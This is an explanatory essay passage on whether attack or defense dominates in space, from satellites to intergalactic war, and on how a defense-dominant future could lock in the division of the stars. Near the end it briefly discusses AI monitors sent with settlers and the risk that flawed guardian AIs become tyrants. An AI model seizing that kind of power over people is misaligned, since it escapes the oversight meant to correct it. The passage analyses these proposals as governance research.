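Goodman, a major in the US Space Force, argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* (2024) that attackers have a growing advantage in Earth orbit. The latest GPS satellites cost about $497 million each, and worldwide navigation needs at least 24 of them, or $11.9 billion worth. Yet in one experiment a $420 radio could jam a drone's GPS receiver at close range, and amplifying the signal to cover a useful distance typically costs tens of thousands of dollars. In 2008 the US Navy destroyed a satellite worth hundreds of millions of dollars with a missile, at a total cost of $40 million to $60 million. Goodman conservatively puts the ratio of the attack's cost to the satellite's value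 at 1 to 4.

These figures compare the price of an attack with the value of its target rather than with the cost of preventing the attack. A jammer affects only the area around it, and a better antenna may protect a receiver for far less than the price of a satellite. The satellite in the 2008 example had stopped working and could not dodge.

Goodman also expects attackers to benefit as spacecraft become more maneuverable and as better tracking makes satellites impossible to hide. The claim about maneuverability assumes that mobility favors attack, a rule Lieber found unreliable on Earth. Goodman's example of the security dilemma is more convincing. A country that can launch rockets at short notice could quickly replace satellites destroyed in an attack, but it could launch weapons just as quickly, and its rivals cannot know which it intends.

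Other military planners think that large numbers of small satellites can reverse the cost advantage. Derek Tournear, a former director of the US Space Development Agency, which buys such satellites, has argued that shooting one down costs more than building it. If a small satellite cost $15 million and an attacker used a $27 million interceptor, the attacker would spend almost twice what the defender lost. Goodman doubts that every military mission can move to small satellites. Having many satellites also gives little protection against jamming or a nuclear explosion that damages many of them at once.

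### The solar system

Once people live on several planets, they could attack one another with asteroids and comets. This is one reason the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling the solar system would make human extinction more likely.

*Colder Wars*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that war in space would favor the attacker even more than nuclear war does. An attack can come from any direction. The Kuiper Belt, a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, contains an estimated 70,000 objects more than 100 kilometers across, and an attacker could start from any of them. Halley's Comet, which is much smaller, has a mass of at least 200 trillion kilograms. At 50 kilometers a second, it would hit with the energy of about 60 million megatons of TNT. Blowing up such an object at the last minute doesn't help much, because the same mass is still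 heading for the planet.

As with asteroids, deflection is the easier task if the defender notices the object early. If we ignore gravity, a sideways push of 2 centimeters a second ten years before impact would shift a comet's path by the Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometers, so that it misses. A day before impact, the push would have to be about 74 meters a second.

These figures assume nobody is steering the comet. Gwern points out that attackers could mount lasers on it to destroy whatever the defenders send. The comet would only have to survive until impact, while the defenders would have to stop it completely. But a planet can hold bigger lasers, protect them under hundreds of meters of rock, and use its oceans to absorb waste heat. Gwern considers it unclear which side has the advantage, and assumes the worst for the rest of the essay.

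Deterrence may also be weaker than it is between nuclear powers. Investigators can trace a nuclear bomb to the country that made it by the mix of isotopes in the fallout. A comet from the victim's own solar system has no such signature, and an attacker could steal one from a third party so that the victim retaliates against the wrong enemy. But according to the essay, existing telescopes could spot a maneuvering space shuttle as far away as the asteroid belt. A society with better telescopes would have a good chance of noticing engines powerful enough to redirect a comet, if it were looking in the right direction.

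### Aiming across light-years

An attacker at a distance *d* sees its target as it was *d*/*c* ago, where *c* is the speed of light. A laser beam then takes another *d*/*c* to arrive, so the attacker has to aim with information that is 2*d*/*c* old. If the target has changed its speed by *v* in a way that nobody could predict, the beam can miss by up to

*v* × 2*d*/*c*

The table shows how large the miss could be when *v* is 1 meter a second, a slow walking pace. An astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, about 150 million kilometers.

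| Distance to the target | Age of the information on arrival | Possible miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km, in Earth orbit | 0.007 seconds | 7 millimeters |
| Earth to Mars, at a typical 12.5 light-minutes | 25 minutes | 1.5 km |
| The nearest star, 4.2 light-years | 8.4 years | 265,000 km |
| Across the Milky Way, 100,000 light-years | 200,000 years | About 40 astronomical units |
| The Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years | 5 million years | About 1,000 astronomical units |

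A planet gets almost no benefit from the delay, because astronomers can predict its orbit very far ahead and its inhabitants can't easily change it.

An attacker who is uncertain where a target is can sweep the beam over every place it might be. Suppose a space habitat can't survive 600 megajoules of energy per square meter, enough to melt about 6 centimeters of steel, and may have changed its speed by 1 kilometer a second. An attacker at the nearest star who controlled the whole output of a star like the Sun could deliver that much energy to every square meter of the area where the habitat might be in about four days. Dodging therefore offers limited protection between neighboring stars, unless the defender has too many habitats for the attacker to hunt down.

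Solid projectiles are slower than light, so they give some warning. The time between seeing the launch and being hit is

(*d*/*c*) × (*c*/*v* − 1)

where *v* is now the projectile's speed. From the nearest star, a projectile at 90 percent of the speed of light gives five or six months' warning, and one at 99 percent gives about 15 days. That may be long enough to fire at the projectile, but hardly long enough to build the weapons to do it.

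### Two galaxies at war

In a November 2025 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge worked through the largest case, in which one civilization occupies the Milky Way and another occupies Andromeda. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours retold it in a 2026 video. Both civilizations are technologically mature and can use the energy of nearly every star in their galaxy, which they capture with Dyson spheres, vast arrays of collectors around each star. Neither can travel faster than light or get around any other known limit of physics.

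The first weapon is a laser. Collectors around many stars could together focus about 10<sup>35</sup> watts on a region a few hundred kilometers across. The victims would get no warning, because no signal could reach them before the light. They might not recognize the weapon in peacetime either, since a civilization would build much the same equipment to send power around its own galaxy.

Millidge proposes that the defenders spread out and keep moving. They would extract the hydrogen from their stars and distribute it among billions of mobile habitats, each with enough fusion fuel for billions of years. The habitats would change their orbits at random every few thousand years. Anything that had to stay near a star or at the galaxy's center would be expendable.

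Small movements would not protect a habitat against a weapon this powerful. If a habitat had changed its speed by 1 meter a second, the laser could take about eight minutes to deliver the lethal dose from the earlier example to every place the habitat might be. For a change of 1 kilometer a second, this would take about 15 years. The defenders' main protection is the size of the galaxy. Sweeping the whole disc of the Milky Way once would take about 130 million years at 10<sup>35</sup> watts, and the habitats would keep moving in the meantime.

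The second weapon is a projectile that travels at 90 percent of the speed of light or more and destroys whatever it hits. It uses more energy than a beam, but it can carry sensors and engines that let it select and follow a target during its approach. Attackers could launch trillions of these projectiles, keep them cold and dark, and have each one split into many smaller ones near the end of its flight.

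Defenders only need to deflect a projectile, because almost any object that misses its target in space will hit nothing else. A laser can blind the projectile's sensors and vaporize part of its surface, which pushes it sideways. The defender's information also improves as the projectile approaches, so the targeting delay that weakens the attacker's lasers matters much less. Detecting the projectiles is harder. Millidge proposes sensors that extend hundreds of thousands of light-years beyond the galaxy, and clouds of dust along the likely routes that would damage the projectiles and make them glow. He expects the search to favor the defender but doesn't consider this guaranteed.

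Invasion ships, the third weapon, have to slow down when they arrive. A ship that travels at half the speed of light and brakes with exhaust leaving its engines at a tenth of the speed of light has to arrive with 243 kilograms of ship and fuel for every kilogram that stops. Its exhaust points at the defenders, and a whole fleet might take thousands of years to brake in their view. Any ships that survived would then face a civilization with all its industry intact, while their supplies were 2.5 million light-years away.

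A serious attack would combine lasers, projectiles and self-replicating probes. The projectiles would leave first, so that they arrived together with the laser beams and overwhelmed the defenders' sensors and lasers. The attackers would then keep firing without seeing the results, because light from the first strike would take 2.5 million years to reach them. Once the defenses were weak enough, the small probes would settle among the ruins and build more lasers. These would be far more dangerous than the lasers in Andromeda, because the probes could aim them using information that was hundreds or thousands of years old instead of five million.

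Millidge concludes that a civilization that had prepared for all this would almost certainly survive, and would use far less energy than its attacker. The attacker would probably use more energy than it could gain by settling what was left of the galaxy. It might still attack out of hatred, or because its target had not yet dispersed. In a war within a galaxy, the defender would have only a small advantage.

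The argument does not show that people who live on planets are safe. Anyone in Andromeda with such a laser could destroy the Earth, and with powerful enough telescopes they could have seen its forests hundreds of millions of years ago. Millidge takes the Earth's survival as some evidence that no hostile civilization of this kind is nearby, though no one would be here to observe it if the Earth had been destroyed.

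### Checking the physics

Two of Millidge's numbers are wrong, and Wiblin repeats both. Millidge says that the laser would vaporize the Earth in 10 microseconds, but pulling the Earth apart takes about 10<sup>32</sup> joules, which a beam of 10<sup>35</sup> watts delivers in a millisecond. Ten microseconds would be right for 10<sup>37</sup> watts, roughly the entire output of a large galaxy. He also gives the longest possible warning of a projectile at 90 percent of the speed of light as 250,000 years, when it is about 280,000. Neither mistake affects the argument, since nobody could react in a millisecond and either warning would be long enough.

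A more thorough critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant*, raises nine objections to the essay but thinks that its conclusion is probably right. The most important one concerns diffraction, which makes every laser beam spread. The radius of the spot it produces is about

1.22 × wavelength × distance / width of the laser

Millidge suggests lasers thousands of kilometers wide. A laser 1,000 kilometers wide using 1-micrometer infrared light would produce a spot with a radius of about 29 million kilometers at Andromeda's distance, instead of a few hundred kilometers. The critique is therefore right that his lasers are much too small, but it puts the required width at 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> meters, whereas its own formula gives about 10<sup>11</sup> meters for a spot with a radius of 300 kilometers. A laser of that width would span about two-thirds of an astronomical unit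 and would fit on one side of a Dyson sphere.

Diffraction does little to weaken even the smaller laser. At 10<sup>35</sup> watts, it would destroy any habitat within its 29-million-kilometer spot in a fraction of a second, and would deliver enough energy to pull the Earth apart in about six hours.

The critique also argues that deflecting a projectile takes much more than a nudge. In its example, it estimates that defenders would need 10<sup>20</sup> joules to push a billion-kilogram projectile 100 kilometers off course in about 4,000 seconds. But accelerating the projectile to 90 percent of the speed of light takes about 10<sup>26</sup> joules. Even on these figures, the attacker uses about a million times as much energy as the defender, as long as the defender sees the projectile coming.

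The critique is also partly right that lasers scattered across a galaxy can't coordinate during a battle, because signals between them travel no faster than light. The lasers couldn't change targets quickly, but attackers could agree on the timing of a first strike a million years ahead. The critique also correctly points out that habitats give off waste heat however widely they spread, but an attacker in Andromeda would see that heat where it was 2.5 million years ago. It refutes Millidge's minor suggestion that defenders could shelter behind a black hole, because a black hole's gravity bends light around it and can focus a beam on whatever is behind it.

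### The price of being hard to hit

Dispersal is a cost of defense, as building Caernarfon Castle was. The most efficient way to use a star may be to surround it with huge structures, which may be too heavy to dodge attacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that abandoning these structures costs a civilization a tenth of its output forever, while its neighbor can turn power transmitters it already owns into weapons at almost no cost. The threat alone might make the civilization abandon its structures. By the cost ratio, the neighbor then has a large advantage in causing harm, even if it could never conquer or destroy a dispersed civilization.

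Dispersal also slows down thinking and production. A signal crosses a computer 1,000 kilometers wide in about 3 milliseconds, but takes eight minutes to travel one astronomical unit and a year to travel a light-year. Minds that need fast communication between their parts have to be compact, which makes them good targets. A civilization can't wait until it sees a threat to disperse, because the first sign of a laser attack is the arrival of the beam. Some civilizations will probably risk staying concentrated, especially if they have had peaceful neighbors for a billion years.

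The defenders must also keep enemies from getting inside. A few self-replicating probes that escaped notice could multiply until they controlled a region of the galaxy, so defenders would have to monitor nearly the whole galaxy, even during a bombardment. Millidge mostly sets aside spying, hacking and attempts to turn part of a civilization against the rest. He suspects that software will favor the defender in the long run, and he assumes a civilization unified enough to resist persuasion. That unity may be hard to maintain across billions of habitats that move at random and seldom communicate.

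His conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption that the two sides are equal. A commenter on Wiblin's video points out that a civilization with a head start of a billion years might send too many projectiles to stop. An attacker with a thousand galaxies could sustain a very unfavorable ratio. The same commenter wonders whether one probe could carry the end of a wormhole, a hypothetical shortcut through space, and let an army through. Another compares the essay to early ideas about flight, when designers expected aircraft to be as stable as boats. Millidge accepts that faster-than-light travel would overturn his analysis. Known physics supports a fairly strong case for the defender when the galaxies are equal, but people have had modern physics for little more than a century, and these civilizations would have had it for millions of years.

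### Hazards that distance may not stop

Some dangers would not need to be aimed. Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, lists threats that could start in one place and spread through a whole galaxy, and argues that with enough independent settlements someone will eventually set one off. Three of them spread by turning whatever they reach into more of themselves:

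- **Vacuum decay.** Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If a large enough bubble of a lower state formed anywhere, it would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
- **Strange matter.** This hypothetical form of matter might convert ordinary matter on contact and scatter fragments that convert more.
- **Self-replicating machines.** Armed probes could copy themselves from star to star and destroy any civilization they found.

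Stone, a researcher at Imperial College London, guesses that vacuum decay has a 50 percent chance of being possible and would certainly end a galactic civilization. He gives strange matter a 20 percent chance of being possible. He is sure that self-replicating machines are possible and puts the chance that they could end such a civilization at 75 percent. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog later named the argument the "vulnerable universe hypothesis", after Bostrom's vulnerable world.

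Space settlement protects people against disasters that strike one planet at a time, but every new settlement is also another place where a disaster that spreads could begin. Toby Ord illustrated this in a reply to Stone. Suppose each planet has a 10 percent chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. Survivors can resettle the planets that fail. With a small number of planets *N*, the chance of losing everything in a century is about

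0.1<sup>*N*</sup> + *N* × 0.000001

| Settled planets | Chance per century of losing them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% |

In this example, six planets is the safest number. Ord chose the figures arbitrarily, but with many other figures the risk would also fall and then rise as the number of planets grows. If people settled 100 billion star systems and wanted to keep the total risk at 1 percent per century, each system's chance of destroying the galaxy would have to stay below one in ten trillion per century.

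The calculation assumes that the settlements act independently and that each could cause the disaster. Ord suggests that most settlements could do without that ability. Some could be uninhabited robotic power stations. In others, people could live with simple technology or in virtual worlds from which they couldn't affect anything outside. Settlements run by similar AI systems with similar values might all avoid the same dangerous experiments, though they might all make the same mistake.

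Stone's solution is a system of government that spreads at least as fast as the settlers, knows every way such a disaster could happen, watches everyone who might cause one, and can stop them. He admits that this is close to a description of God, and he would ban interstellar travel until people have worked out how to create such a government. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that people will probably find a way to enforce the law, for example by sending AI monitors with the settlers. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, expects people to have very capable AI long before they settle other stars, so they should have plenty of time to prepare. The monitors would have to remain reliable for billions of years without supervision, and whoever designed them would hold enormous power over the settlers.

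Finnveden also doubts that self-replicating machines could destroy an advanced civilization, because it could watch for them and destroy them while they were still few. Stone had already argued that machines able to study a defense and redesign themselves would always overcome it eventually. That doesn't follow, because the defenders could redesign their weapons too, and they would start with far more resources. Stone has since come to think that physics favors the defender in space. The machines remain more dangerous if someone releases them in an uninhabited region where they can multiply unseen.

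### Whether anyone could destroy the vacuum

No defense is known against vacuum decay, so the main question is whether anyone could cause it. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 20 physicists, who gave an average chance of 46 percent that the vacuum can decay, according to *Vacuum Decay*, a summary of the results. Their answers fell evenly into three groups, at 0 to 10 percent, 50 percent, and 70 to 95 percent. Finnveden notes that the physicists thought it considerably less likely that technology could trigger the decay.

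*Destroying the universe*, an essay on the physics, compares vacuum decay to bubbles forming in a fizzy drink. A bubble gains energy in proportion to its volume but needs energy in proportion to its surface area, so small bubbles collapse and only those above a critical size grow. The universe has lasted this long because a bubble of the lower vacuum almost never reaches that size by chance.

Starting vacuum decay on purpose would take surprisingly little energy, less than a kilojoule in the case that physicists understand best. The difficulty is bringing together a great many Higgs bosons, which decay almost immediately, in a single coordinated wave that converges on a region far smaller than an atom. Ordinary particle collisions would produce debris that swamps the wave. A very small black hole might also start the decay, although most of the arguments the essay reviews suggest that it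 would not. Making such a black hole might require a particle accelerator nearly as long as the radius of the Milky Way.

The essay puts the chance that an advanced civilization could trigger vacuum decay at about 25 percent. That combines a 10 percent chance through the Higgs field with a 16 percent chance through a theory of gravity that nobody has yet worked out. The essay acknowledges that the second figure is little more than a guess. Cosmic rays have collided at energies far above those of any existing accelerator without triggering vacuum decay, which is some evidence that simpler methods would not trigger it either. But cosmic rays collide two at a time, so they provide almost no evidence about a carefully timed collision of many particles.

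If someone could trigger vacuum decay, the expansion of the universe would limit the damage. The space between distant galaxies is growing, so a bubble that starts here could reach only part of the universe, even if it expanded forever. Sandberg therefore called vacuum decay "only a local problem", but the affected region would include every galaxy that people could ever settle from here, except those that settlers reach before the bubble can catch them.

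Outrunning a bubble is difficult. Under relativity, two probes that leave in opposite directions at 70 percent of the speed of light move apart at 94 percent of it, so a signal or a bubble from one can still reach the other. Dan Keys made this point to correct Jelle Donders, who had suggested in another reply to Stone that probes leaving in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light would separate at almost twice that speed and be permanently out of each other's reach. Only the expansion of space separates the probes for good, and that takes about 20 billion years by an estimate Keys quotes from an AI model.

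*Destroying the universe* models how much of settled space would survive vacuum decay. If settlers spread at the speed of light, the galaxies at the frontier survive, because a bubble that starts behind them never catches up. If settlers are slower and someone triggers the decay soon after arriving in a new galaxy, the bubble overtakes the frontier too. If this happens many times, almost nothing that people have settled survives.

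## What a defense-dominant future would make permanent

If defenders have a large enough advantage, whoever settles a star system first can keep it for as long as the star lasts. Nobody could use force to correct an unfair division of the stars or to end a cruel government in one of the systems. Such a peace would be stable, but its merits would depend heavily on who held what when it began.

### Why the first owners might keep everything

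In his Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot. Conquest has helped keep history changing because new weapons kept overcoming old defenses. At technological maturity, new weapons would stop appearing, and if star systems were then strongly defense-dominant, nobody could take one by force. Owners could still sell them or give them away, but the final distribution would depend heavily on the initial one.

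The claim that star systems would be so well defended is the least certain part of this argument, since Millidge expected defenders to have only a small advantage within a galaxy. Even a large advantage might not protect a small owner from a much bigger one, so the first distribution of star systems would last only if owners held fairly equal shares, small owners formed alliances, or large owners expected to gain nothing from war.

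Settlement could also begin before technological maturity. MacAskill estimates that the energy the Sun emits in a few minutes or hours could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies at close to the speed of light. People might claim star systems while new weapons were still appearing, and the first owners would have to survive every change in the offense-defense balance until maturity.

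### Three ways to divide the stars

MacAskill considers giving star systems to whoever reaches them first, auctioning them, or dividing them by an agreed procedure. As an invented example, take a country with 5 percent of the world's people, 30 percent of its wealth and 80 percent of its capacity to launch probes:

| Rule | The country's share | What the rule could make permanent |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 80% | The balance of power when settlement begins |
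| Auction, with bids in proportion to wealth | 30% | The distribution of wealth at the time of the sale |
| Agreed procedure, here equal shares per person | 5% | The negotiators' views about who deserves a share |

People have already had a smaller version of this argument about the Moon. In The Space Review, a supporter of auctions opposed Alan Wasser, who wanted a race.

Even equal shares of space, which sound fairest, would require agreement on who counts. Foresight Institute's *Space development property rights legal considerations* points out that giving every country one orbital slot leaves small countries with far more bandwidth than they need, and they can sell the excess. Allocating shares by population instead could encourage groups to have more children or move before the count. Digital minds could increase their numbers much faster, and one that copied itself a thousand times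 might claim a thousand shares. MacAskill also asks whether future generations should receive anything, and how much space should remain a nature reserve.

Equal shares might not stay equal either. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario, recommended rather than predicted, in which governments delay AI far more capable than people until 2040. In its epilogue, people can trade their claims to space for assets on Earth, and the wealthy end up controlling most of space. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* compares this to post-Soviet Russia, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply. The essay argues that people would be unequal in lifespan rather than luxuries, because energy could keep a mind running, so someone with a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times as long as someone with one.

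The essay proposes banning the sale of these shares, as the law bans people from selling themselves into slavery. A ban would also prevent harmless trades by people who have no use for a distant star. The essay also proposes allocating only the stars within 1,000 light-years at first and deciding on each more distant shell later. The first round would cover well under 0.1 percent of the Milky Way's stars, so a mistake in it would do little harm.

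### Institutions that last as long as their borders

Defense dominance would protect owners from conquest, but they could still die, change their minds or lose power in a rebellion. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AI able to do any task as well and as cheaply as a person could remove these sources of change too.

They define lock-in as an event that sharply reduces uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. Afterward, only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real chance. A society can therefore keep changing after lock-in. Human extinction would be a lock-in event, but so would many independent groups departing in different directions, if they could never coordinate again.

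A lasting institution would first have to preserve its goals. Written constitutions leave gaps, and the people who wrote them eventually die. An AI system that had discussed many difficult cases with the founders could answer new questions, and its operators could store copies of it in many places. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1 percent chance of corruption per century, and the institution restores all the copies to the majority version at the end of each century. The majority would be wrong about once in 3,400 centuries with three copies, and about once in 80 million centuries with nine.

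The institution would also have to notice if its working AI systems drifted from their goals. To check, it could restart the original system, describe the current situation and ask for a judgment. To guard against a misleading description, it could give several copies different summaries and let them compare their conclusions. If loyal AI systems also ran the army, the police and the power supply, human officials would be unable to stage a coup.

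Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that a civilization could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop developing. They think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, with alien civilizations the most likely threat. They assess what is feasible without predicting what people will choose, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet solved the problem of making advanced AI reliably pursue a chosen goal. The Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”* describes lock-in as one of the weakest parts of the blog's own case for the importance of this century.

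Their argument mostly concerns an institution that dominates the whole world, because rivals could destroy one that didn't. If defense were strongly dominant, an institution that ruled only one star system could last just as long.

### Protection for cruel governments

Hitler meant his regime to last a thousand years, but it fell after twelve because other countries invaded Germany. Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia drove the Khmer Rouge from power in 1979. Strong enough defenses would have kept both regimes safe from foreign armies, just as they would have protected the countries Germany overran.

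Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) applies this concern to space. A cruel civilization could cause far more suffering than factory farming does today, and its neighbors might be powerless to stop it. If people settled 100 billion star systems and one in a million became this cruel, there would be about 100,000 cruel systems. Someone who weighs total happiness against total suffering might accept this for the sake of all the others, but someone who thinks no amount of happiness can justify torture would not.

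Defenses against outsiders can also trap the people inside. East Germany called the Berlin Wall an "anti-fascist protection rampart", but its guards shot people trying to leave. The sensors and weapons around a star system could also be used to stop its residents from leaving. *Characterizing Future Authoritarian Governance* suggests that Western-style democracy may be unusual in space settlements, because leaving would be difficult and survival would require rigid organization. Richer and larger settlements might escape these pressures.

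MacAskill thinks a future dictator could use advanced technology to design subjects who sincerely approve of the regime. Nobody would then want to leave or rebel, so the government might not need to trap anyone. Defenses that only the ruler controls make the ruler harder for both subjects and outsiders to remove, contrary to Buterin's hope that defense supports freedom.

### The case for many lasting powers

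A world government could stop regions from becoming safe havens for cruelty, but nobody could rescue its subjects if it became cruel itself. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that the people most likely to become global dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic. A global dictator would also never have to listen to critics, although moral progress often depends on open debate.

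Suppose each government has a 10 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. With a single world government, the chance that everyone ends up under tyranny is 10 percent. With ten independent governments of equal size, the chance that all ten become tyrannies is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does is 65 percent. Having many governments therefore makes the worst outcome, tyranny for everyone, much less likely, but doesn't by itself reduce the average share of people living under tyranny, which is a tenth in both cases.

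A defense-dominant future could make tyranny rarer if people can compare governments. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were richer and happier. Separate powers could also try different ways of living and copy what worked. If their borders were secure, they would have little reason to race for weapons, as in Jervis's doubly stable world.

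They could also trade, although distance would make agreements harder to enforce. Forethought gives the example of a person on Earth and another in Andromeda who each promise to use some resources as the other wishes. If the one in Andromeda cheats from the start, the one on Earth could keep honoring the deal for more than two million years before finding out. Trade between neighboring planets would not have this problem.

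A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* doubts that a world with many lasting powers would settle into any fixed arrangement, because immortal rivals might fight indefinitely and natural selection might favor some of them over others. This doubt is most plausible if defense has only a small advantage. If the advantage is large, rivals cannot eliminate one another, and once they have claimed every star system, none can grow by settling new ones.

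### Whether the division happens sooner

The competition could end on Earth, in the solar system or among the stars. If one power won on Earth or in the solar system, it could divide the stars as it liked, and defense dominance would then protect that division from attack.

MacAskill expects AI to speed up progress so much that even a small lead on Earth could become decisive. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he adds that the Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A country or company that captured much of that energy could outgrow everyone else without fighting.

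A head start could matter a great deal if machines in space built more machines. If industries doubled in size every year, one with a five-year head start would be 32 times larger than its rival. If they doubled every month, a one-year head start would make it about 4,100 times larger. The leader could also put its solar collectors closer to the Sun, where they would block the light reaching its rivals' collectors.

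It is less clear that anyone could get such a lead. The early stages might look like ordinary asteroid mining, and some of the work could be hidden behind the Sun. But competitors with similar technology would understand the risk of waiting and start building too. Almost none of the necessary machines exist yet, and a program large enough to develop them would be hard to hide. Growth on Earth might also decide the competition before anyone built much in space.

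If no power won in the solar system, the stars would probably go to whoever reached them first. A probe traveling at 90 percent of the speed of light takes about 1,111 years to reach a star 1,000 light-years away. One at 99 percent takes 1,010 years, so it could leave a century later and still arrive first, but it needs nearly five times as much energy per kilogram. Each group would therefore have a reason to spend more energy than its rivals. Forethought warns that in the worst case this race could waste much of the stars' resources. The first group to arrive might also have few defenses in its early years, so a rival that arrived soon afterward could still take the star system.

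### Keeping the first division open

MacAskill would prefer to delay large claims in space until people have had time to think about how to divide it. In work published by Forethought, he suggests that new laws and treaties require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims resources there. Other limits could take effect only if the space economy reached 1 percent of the size of Earth's. Governments might accept such rules because they would give up almost nothing today.

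He also wants major new laws and institutions to expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution should lapse after 19 years, because the Earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent ones started five years later and took four years. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

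Expiry dates work only if someone can enforce them. MacAskill describes how a government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure itself for the next twenty, and then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A temporary world government could become permanent this way before its mandate ran out.

Countries already disagree about much smaller claims. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars them from appropriating the Moon and other celestial bodies. The Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles, hold that extracting resources does not necessarily count as appropriation. The Stimson Center, a Washington research organization, disagrees, arguing that extraction implies ownership, and notes that China and Russia have not joined the accords. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that a serious delay may require more international agreement than is feasible. It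 considers advance rules on property and weapons especially promising. MacAskill thinks that once officials realize large-scale settlement is coming, they may have only a few years to agree on such rules before it begins.

Rules for settling the stars would also have to take effect before the settlers became secure. If a settler's title expired after a thousand years, a settler with strong defenses could ignore the deadline. *A nightwatchman on every probe* makes a proposal similar to Shlegeris's idea of sending AI monitors with the settlers. Every probe would carry a superintelligent AI that stayed more powerful than anyone in the new colony. The AI would stop the colonists from seizing other systems, building weapons that could destroy the galaxy, or causing suffering on a vast scale, but would otherwise let them govern themselves.

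Forethought acknowledges that having an AI enforce a narrow set of rules would also be a lock-in event. If the rules were too strict or too hard to change, they could block moral progress everywhere, and if they were too easy to change, someone could corrupt them. The AI would probably have to monitor every large industrial site, and Forethought says it would probably oppose the proposal without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only those rules.

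They must also choose between giving every colony the same AI and using many designs. A flaw in a shared design could affect every colony. Different designs would limit how far any one flaw could spread, but would make it more likely that at least one design was flawed. Many designs would therefore be safer against a flaw that turned the guardian AIs into tyrants, while a single well-tested design might be safer against vacuum decay, which a failure in one colony could set off.
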